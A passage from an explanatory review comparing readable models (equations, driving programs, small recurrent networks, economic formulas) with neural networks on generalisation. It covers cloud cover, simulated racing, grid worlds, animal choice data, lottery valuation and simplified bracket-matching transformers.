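A and B are short polynomials, and water and ice are in milligrams per kilogram of air. The last part removes up to 94 percentage points of cloud cover when there is hardly any water or ice, and almost nothing when there is a lot. The researchers limit the result to between 0 and 100% and set it to zero in cells without water or ice.

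With 11 adjustable constants, the equation had a mean squared error of 104, or a typical error of about 10 percentage points. The best network, which used all 24 inputs, had a mean squared error of 30.5, or about 5.5 points. A network with only four inputs was also slightly more accurate than the equation, so the extra inputs don't fully explain the difference. The equation was more accurate than the best polynomial, which had a mean squared error of 191.

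Grundner and colleagues then tested the models on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines a weather model with observations. Its cells contain noticeably different amounts of water and ice from those in the earlier data. Without retuning, every model did badly, though the networks did best, with errors of about 300. They then retuned all the models on small samples of the new data. The table compares mean squared errors; the second row is calculated from the summary scores in their paper.

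| Data for retuning | Equation | Networks with five or six inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One column of air at one moment | 148 | 200 |
| 100 columns at 1,368 moments | about 62 | about 25 to 29 |

The equation was clearly better than the networks when retuned on a single column, but the networks were better once the sample covered 32 moments over a year. This fits the first section's account of bias and variance, since the equation has only 11 constants to retune. The paper's claim that the equation transfers better than the other models holds only when data are scarce.

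According to Grundner and colleagues, Ross and colleagues (2023) found an equation for ocean eddies that performed about as well as neural networks and generalised better. However, the Ross team used idealised data and selected some of the terms by hand. Their equation also relies on high-order spatial derivatives, which a climate model may be unable to calculate.

The cloud equation also makes errors easier to find and correct, an advantage that accuracy scores don't measure. Grundner and colleagues saw from its derivative that, in dry air at average temperatures, it predicted less cloud as humidity rose, which makes no physical sense. They worked out where this happens and put a lower limit on the humidity that enters the equation. The change affects about 1% of cases and does not reduce accuracy on the simulation data. Their 24-input network makes the same kind of mistake at humidities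 above 95%, and they say it would be difficult to correct in a similar way.

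## Simulated racing: driving programs against neural drivers on new tracks

Unlike the predictive models in the previous sections, a driver takes actions that affect what happens next, so a small mistake can put the car somewhere it never went in training. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to drive in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator, and used it to find a short driving program. The network was faster than the program on its training tracks but crashed on all four new tracks, which the program completed. In 2025 another team changed the reward and trained neural drivers that could also complete those four tracks.

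Both kinds of driver are policies, meaning rules that turn observations into actions. At each moment the driver gets readings from 29 sensors and sets the acceleration and steering. The network learned its policy by reinforcement learning. The simulator gave it a reward at every moment, based on the car's speed, its angle to the track and its distance from the centre line, and training adjusted the network's weights to increase the total reward.

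### Finding a program by imitating the network

Searching directly for a program with a high reward is difficult, because a tiny change to a constant can turn a clean lap into a crash. Imitation guides the search better, since one program can match the network's actions more closely than another even if both crash. Verma and colleagues also restricted the search to programs built from PID controllers, which could use if-statements to switch between them. They call this structure a sketch. A PID controller is a standard engineering method for holding a quantity near a target, as cruise control does with speed. The search has five steps.

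1. Let the network drive a lap, and record the sensor readings and its actions.
2. List short programs that fit the sketch and tune their constants to match the recorded actions. Try the closest matches on the track and keep the one with the highest reward.
3. Let this program drive a lap. It will get into situations that the network never met, so work out what the network would have done in each and add these cases to the record.
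4. List programs with a similar structure, tune their constants, and keep the one with the smallest total difference from the network's actions.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops rising.

The researchers tested each part of this method by removing it. When they removed either the extra cases from step 3 or the sketch, the search found no program in 12 hours that could complete a race. Without the network, the search found a program for the easier of the two training tracks, but it took 2:07 per lap, compared with 1:01 for the program found by imitating the network. On the harder track, Aalborg, the search without the network found no program.

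The finished program describes the network poorly, however. Its steering varied only about a quarter as much as the network's during a race, and Verma and colleagues do not report how often their actions were similar. The program also scored lower than the network on three simpler tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

### Reading the acceleration program

The published acceleration program comes from Aalborg. The original writes out the same formula twice, with different targets, so it can be shortened to this:

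```
if position is between −0.001 and 0.001, target = 0.44
else target = 0.40

acceleration =  3.97 × (target − latest RPM)
             +  0.01 × (sum of target − RPM over the last five readings)
             + 48.79 × (previous RPM − latest RPM)
```

RPM is the engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1, and position is the car's distance from the centre line. The program does not use the other 27 sensors.

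- The if-statement sets a slightly higher engine speed when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track.
- The 3.97 line accelerates when the engine is below the target and slows the car when it is above.
- The 0.01 line adds a small correction if the engine has been off target for several readings.
- The 48.79 line resists sudden changes. If the engine speed is rising quickly, it reduces the acceleration before the engine reaches the target.

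Suppose the car is off centre and the last five RPM readings were all 0.30. The three lines give 0.397, 0.005 and 0, so the car accelerates at about 0.40. If the first four readings were 0.29 and only the latest was 0.30, the last line gives −0.488 and the total is about −0.09, so the program eases off even though the engine is still well below its target.

The program is easy to work through by hand, but it is harder to tell what its if-statement does on the track. If positions run from −1 at one edge to 1 at the other, the higher target applies only within 5 millimetres of the centre of a track 10 metres wide. The car may settle that close to the centre on long straights and leave it in bends, which would make the condition a crude detector of straights, or the condition may almost never be true. Someone would have to run the program to find out how often each target applies. Programs without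 if-statements were just as fast on the easier track and about six seconds slower per lap on Aalborg.

The acceleration program uses no information about the road ahead, and neither does the steering program, a single PID controller that keeps the car near the centre. The car can't brake before it reaches a bend, so it has to travel at a speed that suits the bends. On the easier track, the search produced targets of 0.64 and 0.60 instead of 0.44 and 0.40.

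### The original result

On the easier track, G-Track-1 (CG-Speedway-1 in the 2018 paper), the neural driver averaged 54 seconds per lap and the program 61 seconds. On Aalborg, the neural driver averaged 109 seconds and the program 158 seconds. Aalborg is 2,588 metres long, so their average speeds were about 85 km/h and 59 km/h.

For each training track, Verma and colleagues then tested the drivers on two other tracks of similar difficulty. The program completed all four new tracks, and the neural driver crashed on all of them. On Ruudskogen it crashed after 3,232 metres, 42 metres short of a full lap. The researchers concluded that the programs transferred much better, and suggested that a well-designed sketch keeps a driver from fitting its training track too closely.

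The program was slower than the neural driver, used two sensors instead of 29 and could represent far fewer ways of driving. Any of these differences could explain why it crashed less.

### Halving the reward for speed

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the program succeeded because it drove slowly. They give the reward as

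β × V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V × |d|,

where V is the car's speed, θ is its angle to the direction of the track and d is its distance from the centre line. The original reward has β = 1. They trained new neural drivers with β = 0.5, which halves the reward for speed along the track and leaves the two penalties unchanged.

If the car points straight along the track, the reward formula reduces to V × (β − |d|). On the centre line, going faster still earns more under the cautious reward. At d = 0.6, the original reward is 0.4 × V, which rises with speed, but the cautious reward is −0.1 × V, which falls. A fast car tends to drift wide in a bend, and the cautious reward penalises this.

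The table shows average lap times, or how far the car got before crashing. Training tracks are in bold, each followed by its two test tracks.

| Track | Program | Neural driver, β = 1 | Neural driver, β = 0.5 | Cautious neural drivers that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **G-Track-1** | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed, 1,608 m | 1:48 | 10 of 13 |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed, 1,902 m | 1:54 | 9 of 13 |
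| **Aalborg** | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed, 1,688 m | 3:13 | 4 of 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed, 3,232 m | 2:46 | 4 of 4 |

Most of the cautious drivers that learned a training track could also complete new ones. Rajabpour and colleagues report success rates of 76% on G-Track-2 and 69% on E-Road. On the tracks in the lower half of the table, the neural drivers were also faster than the program, by 33 seconds per lap on Ruudskogen.

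Those percentages leave out the drivers that failed in training. Of all 30 drivers trained on G-Track-1, a third completed G-Track-2 and 30% completed E-Road. Excluding the failures makes sense for testing whether a driver that has learned one track can handle another, and a developer could discard them before trying a new track, but it hides how unreliable the training was. The four successes out of four are also weak evidence of a high success rate, since they would happen one time in 16 if each driver had only a 50% chance.

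The cautious reward may make learning harder. In an earlier study by Verma's group, 24% of neural drivers trained with the same algorithm failed on G-Track and 40% failed on Aalborg. With the cautious reward, 57% failed on G-Track and 73% on Aalborg. A plausible explanation is that a neural driver that keeps drifting off centre early in training gets more reward by standing still than by moving. However, the two teams' set-ups differ, so the reward may not be the cause.

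### Speed or the form of the program?

The cautious drivers show that a driver can cope with new tracks without being a short program. They are weaker evidence about why the original neural drivers crashed, because Rajabpour and colleagues copied the results for the program and for β = 1 from the 2018 paper. Their own training set-up might have produced drivers that transferred better even with the original reward. Rajabpour and colleagues also suggest that programs would crash on new tracks if the search found faster programs, but they did not test this. A cleaner experiment would train both programs and networks with both rewards and the same sensors.

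In *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Le and colleagues (2019) found some evidence that driving programs generalise to new tracks better than neural drivers. To produce the programs, they alternated between improving a driver with a neural network and converting the result back into a program. They trained 25 drivers of each kind on each of five tracks and tested them on the other four, giving 20 combinations of training and test track. At least half the programs finished the test track in 10 of these combinations, while at least half the neural drivers did so in only two.

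Part of that gap comes from failures in training. On two of the five tracks, most neural drivers never learned to complete a lap, so they had little chance on any other track. In the remaining 12 combinations, the programs succeeded in five and the neural drivers in two, and in both of those the neural drivers were faster. Neural drivers trained on Aalborg took 91 seconds for a lap of G-Track, compared with 201 seconds for programs trained on Aalborg. So a neural driver trained with the ordinary reward can sometimes transfer well without driving slowly, at least from a difficult track to an easier one.

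In the same study, Verma and colleagues also trained decision trees, which were about as fast as the neural drivers on the training tracks. They say that the trees transferred better than the neural drivers but worse than the programs, which suggests that speed doesn't fully explain how well a driver transfers. However, the search for both trees and programs started from a hand-written controller that was very slow but never crashed, and both may have kept some of its caution.

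Speed and form are in a sense compatible explanations, because a program with one or two target engine speeds and no view of the road cannot race at the limit and so has to drive carefully. Similarly, the restricted form of the halo formula in the previous section made it less accurate than the network on the training data but more accurate beyond them. But a developer who wants a careful driver can also keep the network and use the reward to encourage careful driving.

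The re-examination did not challenge the program's other advantages. Verma and colleagues used standard software to prove that the program never makes a large jump in acceleration when engine-speed readings are nearly constant. The tools available in 2018 could not verify a network as large as their neural driver. Verma and colleagues also blocked the engine-speed and position sensors half the time, which should hurt the program most because it depends on them. The program still drove 1,976 metres on G-Track-1 before crashing, while the neural driver drove 21.

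### Grid worlds: giving the network the program's view

Differences in inputs can mislead in the same way as differences in reward. LEAPS, a 2021 system, writes programs for Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. It first trains a network to map programs to points so that programs at nearby points behave similarly, then searches the points for a program with a high reward. The programs can use loops and if-statements, but they can check only the robot's immediate surroundings, such as whether the square ahead is clear.

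The neural policies in the original comparison either took the whole grid as input or combined the narrow view with an LSTM's memory. Rajabpour and colleagues trained a much simpler network whose inputs were the narrow view and the robot's last action. The last action matters because a robot on a staircase can have the same surroundings whether it is going up or down.

All the policies were trained on grids of 8 × 8 or 12 × 12 squares. The table shows their average scores on 100 × 100 grids, where a score of 1 is a complete success.

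| Task | LEAPS program | Network, whole grid | LSTM, narrow view | Simple network, narrow view and last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb stairs | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Escape a maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Top off markers | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Four corners | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Harvest markers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The simple network solved four of the five tasks, including two that LEAPS had not solved. The network with a view of the whole grid scored 1.00 on small staircases and mazes but failed completely on large ones. With the narrow view, a policy can learn a rule such as "follow the right-hand wall", which works in a maze of any size. But the full view helped on small harvesting grids, where the network that had it scored 0.90 and the simple network scored 0.59.

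The narrow view alone was not enough, because the LSTM had it too and often failed even on small grids. Rajabpour and colleagues also chose the simple network's settings from 216 combinations, using its scores on small grids, and took the other results from the 2021 study. Less careful tuning may therefore explain some of the LSTM's failures, but it cannot explain why the full-view network scored perfectly on small mazes and zero on large ones.

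The simple network may also be readable in practice. The environment's code lists four yes-or-no readings for the narrow view: whether the squares ahead, left and right are each clear, and whether there is a marker. Combined with the five possible last actions, these give 80 different inputs. If the network used these readings, someone could run it on every input and write its whole policy as an 80-row table.

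### Parking: two measures of success

The parking task is to drive out of a space between two parked cars. The gap between the cars is 12.0 to 13.5 units long in training and 11.0 to 12.0 in the test. In 2020, Inala and colleagues introduced programs for this task that switch between a few fixed actions. A program might drive forward and left until the car in front is too close, then backward and right, repeating this until the way out is clear.

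Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 such programs and 15 neural networks and gave each policy 100 starting positions.

| Measure | Programs, training | Programs, test | Networks, training | Networks, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of positions solved | 26% | 16% | 86% | 18% |
| Policies that solved all 100 | 2 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

On average, the networks solved a slightly larger share of the test positions than the programs did. Two of the 30 programs and none of the 15 networks solved every test position, but that is not much of a difference. If both kinds of policy were equally likely to solve every position, both successes would fall among the programs 44% of the time.

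A developer would probably keep only the policies that solved every training position. Two programs and six networks did so, and both programs also solved every test position, while none of the networks did. The programs therefore look better for this purpose, though eight policies are too few to be sure. The networks' results also depend on a reward that Rajabpour and colleagues had to design, because the original task did not include one suitable for reinforcement learning.

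### A maze that needs memory

Rajabpour and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks are too easy to show what programs can do, and propose a maze with corridors two squares wide. A robot in a narrow maze always has a wall beside it to follow, but in a wider one it may need to remember where it has been. Networks often have trouble learning to store and retrieve information the way a program does with a list.

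The program came from FunSearch, a method in which a language model writes programs, a scorer runs them, and the best ones guide the next attempts. After 21 rounds, FunSearch produced breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that keeps a queue of squares to visit. It checks all squares one step from the start, then all squares two steps away, and so on. When it reaches the goal, it has found a shortest path.

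The program scored 1.00 on mazes of both 20 × 20 and 100 × 100 squares. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, scored 0.09 and 0.11 respectively.

The scores make the evidence for programs look much stronger than it is. The program's score comes from a single run of FunSearch, while the network's is an average over 30 training runs. The network also failed on the small mazes, so the test does not show whether a network that had learned them could generalise.

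The program and the network also had different inputs. The published program reads the positions of all the walls and the goal, plans the whole route with breadth-first search, and then moves the robot. Planning first means the robot doesn't have to follow the search itself, which jumps between squares that may be far apart. The network saw only the squares around it. Rajabpour and colleagues had corrected this kind of unequal comparison in the other grid worlds, but here the program has the advantage. A fair test would give the network the full map or limit the program to the squares around the robot.

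### Programs written by language models in 2026

The critics have since restated their argument in *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, where Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues say that neural policies can match or exceed the programs on the racing, grid-world and parking tasks. They ask whether a certain kind of policy can represent a solution that generalises, and whether training can find it, rather than whether programs generalise better. They argue that both programs and networks could represent such solutions in these tasks, but that the networks needed changes to their training to find them.

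*DiPRL* (2026) acknowledges that its method, which learns programs made only of if-else rules, may produce a readable but inferior program when a task calls for a loop.

Language models have made it easier to find good programs. *Code to Control* (2026) uses one to write programs for six Atari games and compares them with PPO, a standard method for training neural policies. Its program for Pong needed seven calls to the language model and about 25,000 steps of play. After 20 million steps of training, PPO was still behind the programs on three of the six games. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) found 59-line programs for a simulated moon landing that succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 60% for PPO, but their average reward was lower because they tended to either land well or fail completely.

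A language model already has knowledge that a network trained from scratch must learn by playing, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of using a program instead of a network either. *EliteTable* (2026) is explicit about this. Its prompts describe the task, and for a walking robot they also explain the sensors, the order of the motors and the reward. The finished program doesn't receive the reward when it runs, but the language model had a description of how the reward worked when it wrote the program.

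*Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) removes one such difference by making every controller use the same restricted language, so it can compare how well a coding agent and an exhaustive search find programs. In racing, Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, tested a single neural policy on 100 vehicles it had not trained with, rather than on new tracks as in the 2018 comparison. Running a driving program on the same 100 vehicles would be a useful next test, since a fixed target engine speed that is safe in one car may be too fast in another.

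## Human and animal choices: tiny networks, short programs and economic formulas

The driving programs in the previous section had to choose good actions. Psychologists and neuroscientists instead record the choices of a person or animal that is learning from rewards, and want a model that predicts the next choice. Such a model needs to make the same mistakes as its subject, even if that means winning fewer rewards.

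In a typical experiment, a monkey repeatedly chooses between two options. One gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. At some point between the 30th and 50th trials, the probabilities swap without warning, and the monkey has to detect the swap from its rewards. Researchers call this task reversal learning.

### The classical model

The usual model comes from reinforcement learning. It keeps a value for each option and updates the value of the chosen one after every trial:

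new value = old value + α × (reward − old value).

The reward is 1 or 0, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The model then predicts the next choice with

probability of A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B))),

where a larger β means that the subject picks the option with the higher value more consistently.

Suppose α = 0.3, β = 5, and the values of A and B are 0.5 and 0.4. The model predicts a 62% chance that the monkey chooses A. If the monkey chooses A and gets a reward, A's value rises to 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65, and the chance of choosing A again rises to 78%. Without a reward, A's value falls to 0.35 and the chance falls to 44%.

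This model has two fitted parameters, α and β, and two variables that change from trial to trial. Over the years, researchers have added terms for forgetting, habit and a preference for one side, but they can only add terms that somebody has thought of.

### Networks with one to four units

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, let a small network learn the update rule instead. The network is recurrent, and its memory is one number, h, per unit. After every trial, each unit updates its number with

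new h = z × old h + (1 − z) × candidate.

The network computes both z and the candidate from its memory, the last choice and what followed. If z were constant and the candidate were the reward, this would be the classical update with α = 1 − z. Because z can change, the network can learn faster in some situations than in others.

The researchers used eight existing datasets covering six tasks. In the two-stage tasks, each first-stage option usually leads to one of two states but sometimes to the other, and the state determines the chance of a reward. In one version, the two options' usual destinations also swap from time to time.

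| Task | Subjects | Trials | Units in the best networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal learning | 2 monkeys, 10 mice | 82,509 in total | 2 |
| Two-stage | 4 rats, 10 mice | 167,931 in total | 2 |
| Two-stage with swapped destinations | 17 mice | 230,237 in total | 4 |
| Reversal learning with three options | 1,010 people | 160 each | 5–20 |
| Four options with drifting rewards | 918 people | 150 each | 5–20 |
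| Original two-stage | 1,961 people | up to 200 each | 5–20 |

Ji-An and colleagues scored each model by the probabilities it gave to the subject's actual choices on held-out trials. On the animal data, the best tiny networks beat all 30-plus classical models and did as well as larger networks. A network with a given number of units also beat every classical model with the same number of changing variables. This comparison favours the networks in one respect, because those with one or two units have 40 to 80 fitted parameters, while the classical models have 2 to 10.

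The researchers describe some of the improvements as numerically modest. Large improvements are unlikely because the choices are partly random. Suppose a monkey chooses A 80% of the time in a certain situation. A model that predicts 80% and one that predicts 70% both name A as the likelier choice, so both are right 80% of the time. Their average losses, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice, are 0.500 and 0.526, and no model can average below 0.500. As in the reoffending data, noise makes a good model and a slightly wrong one look similar. But over 1,000 trials the difference adds up to about 26, so the choices are over a hundred billion times as probable under the better model. Researchers can therefore be sure that one model is better even if it hardly improves the prediction of any single choice.

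Nobody knows the lowest possible loss for a real monkey, so the researchers also simulated subjects that followed classical models. The tiny networks predicted these subjects' choices as well as the true model did, and the best network had as many units as the true model had variables. This is good evidence that the method finds a simple strategy when there is one. The number of units is less certain for real animals, because adding units sometimes made predictions worse, which the researchers attribute to a lack of data. More trials might therefore reveal a more complicated strategy.

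### Reading a one-unit network

With a single unit, the subject's current preference summarises everything the network remembers. Ji-An and colleagues express this preference as

L = log(probability of A ÷ probability of B),

which is zero when the subject is indifferent. They plot the change in L after a trial against L before it. In reversal learning this gives four curves, one for each combination of choice and reward.

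The plot is easiest to understand for a classical model with one variable, in which B's value is always minus A's. The two equations above then give

change in L = α × (target − L),

where the target is 2β after a reward from A, −2β after a reward from B, and 0 after no reward. Each curve is a straight line with slope −α that crosses zero at its target. For example, with α = 0.3 and β = 2, a subject at L = −2 has only a 12% chance of choosing A. If it does choose A and gets a reward, L rises by 0.3 × (4 + 2) = 1.8, and the chance of choosing A again becomes 45%.

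A Bayesian model, which tracks the probability that A is currently the better option, produces a different plot. The model treats a failure of A like a reward from B, and one surprising outcome barely changes the probability when it is already close to 0 or 1.

The network fitted to one monkey looked more like the classical model. Unrewarded trials moved it towards indifference, and surprising rewards changed its preference a lot. It also differed from every classical model in three ways:

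- Its lines were curved, so the learning rate depended on how strong the preference already was.
- The curves for unrewarded A and unrewarded B separated at strong preferences, which suggests that the tendency to repeat a choice also depended on preference.
- The targets for A and B were at unequal distances from zero, which shows a bias towards A after rewards.

Someone with a ruler and a printed copy of the four curves could work out the network's next prediction without looking at its weights. The network is therefore readable by the simulatability test in the first section, at least in graphical form.

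### Turning a two-unit network into an equation

For two units, the researchers draw a map with one unit on each axis and arrows showing how each kind of trial moves the network. The map for one monkey showed something unexpected. After an unrewarded choice, the value of the chosen option moved towards the value of the other option instead of towards zero:

new value = old value + α₀ × (value of the other option − old value).

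Suppose the chosen option has a value of 0.8, the other has 0.4, and both α and α₀ are 0.25. After three failures, the classical rule lowers the chosen value to 0.34, so a monkey following it would now prefer the other option. The new rule lowers the value only to 0.57, and further failures can't take it below 0.4. Under this rule, failures can at most make the monkey indifferent, and it needs a reward from the other option before it prefers that one.

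Ji-An and colleagues put this rule into a classical model with four fitted parameters. The resulting model beat models with the usual kind of forgetting and nearly matched the two-unit network. As with the halo network in the dark matter study, the network was useful mainly for finding a better equation, which researchers can use on its own. Because the rule came from a network fitted to one monkey, success on other animals would be stronger evidence for it than success on that monkey.

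Rats and mice showed another new pattern in the two-stage tasks. When a choice led to its unusual destination and then to a reward, some animals became indifferent between the two choices. The effect was stronger in animals that earned more rewards, with a correlation of 0.62.

The same plots can help interpret a network trained to win rewards. Earlier researchers had concluded that such a network planned ahead using a model of the two-stage task, but its plot looked more like that of an agent using Bayesian inference to work out which state was currently better.

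### How much data each model needs

The tiny networks beat the classical models only when they had 500 to 3,000 trials from a subject. With less data the classical models did better, as one would expect of models with so few parameters. Animal experiments often produce thousands of trials per subject, but the human datasets had at most 200.

The researchers got round this with distillation. They trained a large teacher network on data from all subjects, with each choice labelled by subject, then trained a small student network on one subject's trials to match the teacher's probabilities. For one mouse, the student needed 350 trials to beat the best classical model, while a network trained without a teacher needed 3,000.

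This shows that the teacher helped, but the teacher had learned from other mice, which gave the student an advantage over the classical model. The researchers describe fitting the classical models to one subject at a time. Letting those models share information between subjects too, for example by pulling each mouse's learning rate towards the group average, would show how much of the student's lead comes from being a network.

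Even with distillation, the best-fitting models of human choices needed 5 to 20 units, although student networks with two to four units beat classical models with the same number of variables. UC San Diego's news release *How Do We Reach Decisions* quotes Mattar calling the networks "small enough to be understood". That is fair for networks with one or two units, but a standard 20-unit network of this type has 1,200 weights between its units alone, and its behaviour can't be drawn as a map because the map would need 20 dimensions.

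For networks with more than two units, Ji-An and colleagues instead fit a linear equation to the network's changes from trial to trial. In the task with drifting rewards, they found that a reward sometimes lowered the values of options the person had not chosen. Adding such effects to the classical models improved their predictions. But the linear equation only approximates the network, so this method is closer to explaining a black box afterwards than to reading a model directly.

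### Programs written by a language model

A search can also produce readable code from the start. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (2025), Castro and colleagues adapted FunSearch, the method that found the maze program described in the racing section, to look for programs that give high probabilities to the subjects' actual choices. They say the resulting programs can readily be interpreted as hypotheses about how people and animals learn.

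*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve, a successor to the system that Castro and colleagues used, to repeated games of rock-paper-scissors. The search starts with a program that plays each move a third of the time, the game's equilibrium strategy. In each round of the search, a language model receives a description of the problem, a parent program, a few earlier programs and their scores, and writes a new version. The model can change the program's structure as well as its constants, whereas someone training a network has to fix the structure in advance.

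The language model can draw on theories of human behaviour from its training data. This probably helps it write programs that psychologists recognise, but also makes it harder to tell whether the search discovered a strategy or the model reproduced one from the literature.

A good score doesn't guarantee a short program either. A common statistical measure, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), rewards a close fit and penalises the number of fitted parameters. The rock-paper-scissors study notes that BIC is a poor measure of readability. A five-line program and a 50-line program get the same penalty if each has four fitted parameters.

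*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that work of this kind has mostly checked how well programs fit and whether they broadly agree with theory, and less often whether their structure is plausible. It adds three checks that human modellers usually make: whether the data can determine each parameter, whether the program's causal steps are consistent, and whether the fitted parameters correlate with separate measures of people's traits.

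The first check matters even for code that is easy to follow. For example, a program might multiply every reward by a "reward sensitivity" and later multiply the learned values by β. If all values start at zero, a sensitivity of 2 with β = 3 makes the same predictions as a sensitivity of 3 with β = 2. A psychologist who compared the reward sensitivities of two patients would therefore be comparing arbitrary numbers.

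### Economic formulas within one group and across groups

Economists have been writing short formulas for choices for much longer, and one study has tested theirs on genuinely different data. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) compared such formulas with two flexible methods for predicting how people value lotteries. People wrote these formulas without copying a network, so the results show how a readable model can generalise but don't measure the benefit of distillation.

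In the experiments, a participant states the sure amount that would be as good as a lottery, such as $3 for a 50% chance of $10. If all prizes are gains, expected utility theory predicts this amount with one fitted parameter, η:

sure amount = (p × x^(1−η) + (1 − p) × y^(1−η))^(1 ÷ (1−η)),

where x and y are the prizes and p is the probability of x. A larger η means more dislike of risk.

Cumulative prospect theory has four fitted parameters. Two of them describe how people value gains and losses, and the other two replace the probability p with a weight:

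w(p) = δp^γ ÷ (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

With δ = 0.8 and γ = 0.6, for example, a 5% chance gets a weight of 12%. This can explain why people overpay for long shots.

The flexible methods were a random forest and kernel regression, which predicts the value of a lottery mainly from the answers for similar lotteries. The data came from 44 groups of participants in 14 published papers, and each group gave between 72 and 8,906 answers.

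Andrews and colleagues first trained and tested each method within the same group. Both flexible methods beat both formulas in 38 of the 44 groups, though not by much. On average, prospect theory's error was 6% larger than the forest's, and expected utility's was 21% larger. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) lists other areas where machine learning now predicts better than classic economic models, including bargaining and people's future jobs and wages.

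The researchers then trained each method on one group and tested it on another. They call the resulting error the transfer error. Some groups are harder to predict than others because their members disagree more about the same lottery, and no model that sees only the lottery can predict those differences. To allow for this, the researchers also calculate

normalised transfer error = transfer error ÷ lowest error of any method fitted to the new group itself.

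A score of 1 means that training elsewhere made the predictions no worse. The middle 90% of scores ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. Both sometimes transferred almost perfectly, but the forest's failures were much worse.

### Why the formulas transferred better

The formulas outperformed the forest mostly because the test lotteries were new, not because the people were. One of the 14 papers covered 30 countries, and nearly all its participants valued the same 27 lotteries. When Andrews and colleagues trained on one country and tested on another, the formulas and the flexible methods had practically the same range of transfer errors. If the forest's main problem had been learning quirks of one group that other groups don't share, the formulas should have done better here too.

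Suppose, in an example adapted from the paper, that a model learns only that people value a 50% chance of $10 at $3. Expected utility fits this with η = 0.42. (The paper gives about 0.64, but that would predict $1.46.) A decision tree fits it by predicting $3 for everything. If a new group values the same lottery at $4, both models are wrong by $1. But suppose a new lottery pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. Expected utility predicts $10.87, while the tree still predicts $3.

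The researchers also tried to predict, from the lotteries alone, how much worse the forest would transfer than prospect theory. A second random forest predicted this best, but they found it too opaque to learn from, so they looked at a decision tree with a single split, based on whether the larger prize varied at all in the training data. It didn't vary in three groups, and for models trained on those groups the tree predicted that the first forest's error would be 5.47 times that of prospect theory. For models trained on the other groups, it predicted 1.43 times. The tree reduced squared error by 32% relative to a constant guess, compared with 70% for the second forest.

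These results don't show that neural networks would transfer as badly, because Andrews and colleagues tested none. Their two flexible methods are also especially weak outside the training data. A random forest averages answers from its training data, so it can never predict more than the highest of them. The kernel method's predictions shrink towards zero for lotteries unlike those in its training data. The formulas' advantage was smaller when the researchers trained on three groups instead of one.

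The formulas also benefit from assuming that, if all prizes are gains, doubling both prizes doubles the predicted sure amount. A forest could have the same advantage if it predicted the sure amount as a share of the larger prize, because what it learned from $10 lotteries would then apply to $20 ones. Testing such a forest would separate the benefit of a short formula from the benefit of this assumption.

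A flexible model can also learn such assumptions from a formula. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* reverses the usual direction of distillation by training a neural network first on artificial data from an economic model and then on real data. The network predicted the prices of financial options substantially better than both the economic model and methods that used only real data. Economists can read the model's formula, but not the corrections that the network learned from real prices.

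## Bracket matching: simplified transformers outside their training data

Most researchers in the previous sections wanted their simple models to predict something in the world, such as deaths or densities. Someone who simplifies a network to find out what it will do in a new situation needs the simple model to match the network on unfamiliar data. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether simplified models do this, using small transformers that complete strings of brackets.

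In a balanced string, brackets close in the reverse of the order they opened, so `([])` is balanced and `([)]` is not. The depth at any point is the number of brackets still open. The researchers trained their networks on 200,000 balanced strings with 20 types of bracket and a depth of up to 10. They measured how often a network chose the right closing bracket when the matching opening bracket was at least ten positions back. Guessing among the 20 types would be right 5% of the time.

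A string's structure is its order of opening and closing brackets, ignoring their types. The examples below come from a miniature version with three types and a maximum training depth of two, where the training data include `[[]()]`.

| Test | Example | What is new | Original network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar structure | `({}[])` | the types of bracket | perfect |
| Unseen structure | `{[]}({})` | the order of opening and closing | nearly perfect |
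| Greater depth | `(){[{}]}` | a depth of three | about 75% |

### How the network finds the right bracket

The networks have two layers, each with one attention head. They seem to have learned something close to an algorithm that other researchers had written by hand. The first layer computes the current nesting depth from the whole string so far. The second layer finds the most recent opening bracket at that depth, which is the one to close next.

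In `([{}`, for example, the depths at the four positions are 1, 2, 3 and 2. The current depth is 2, and the most recent opening bracket at depth 2 is `[`, so the next closing bracket must be `]`.

To find that bracket, the second layer computes two lists of 32 numbers at each position, a query and a key. It compares the current query with the keys so far, and the better a key matches, the more attention its position gets. Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in three ways, one at a time:

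- They found the few directions in which the queries and keys varied most across 1,000 training strings, and discarded everything else.
- They sorted the queries and the keys into clusters, and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.
- They gave all the attention to the best-matching position, instead of spreading it over several.

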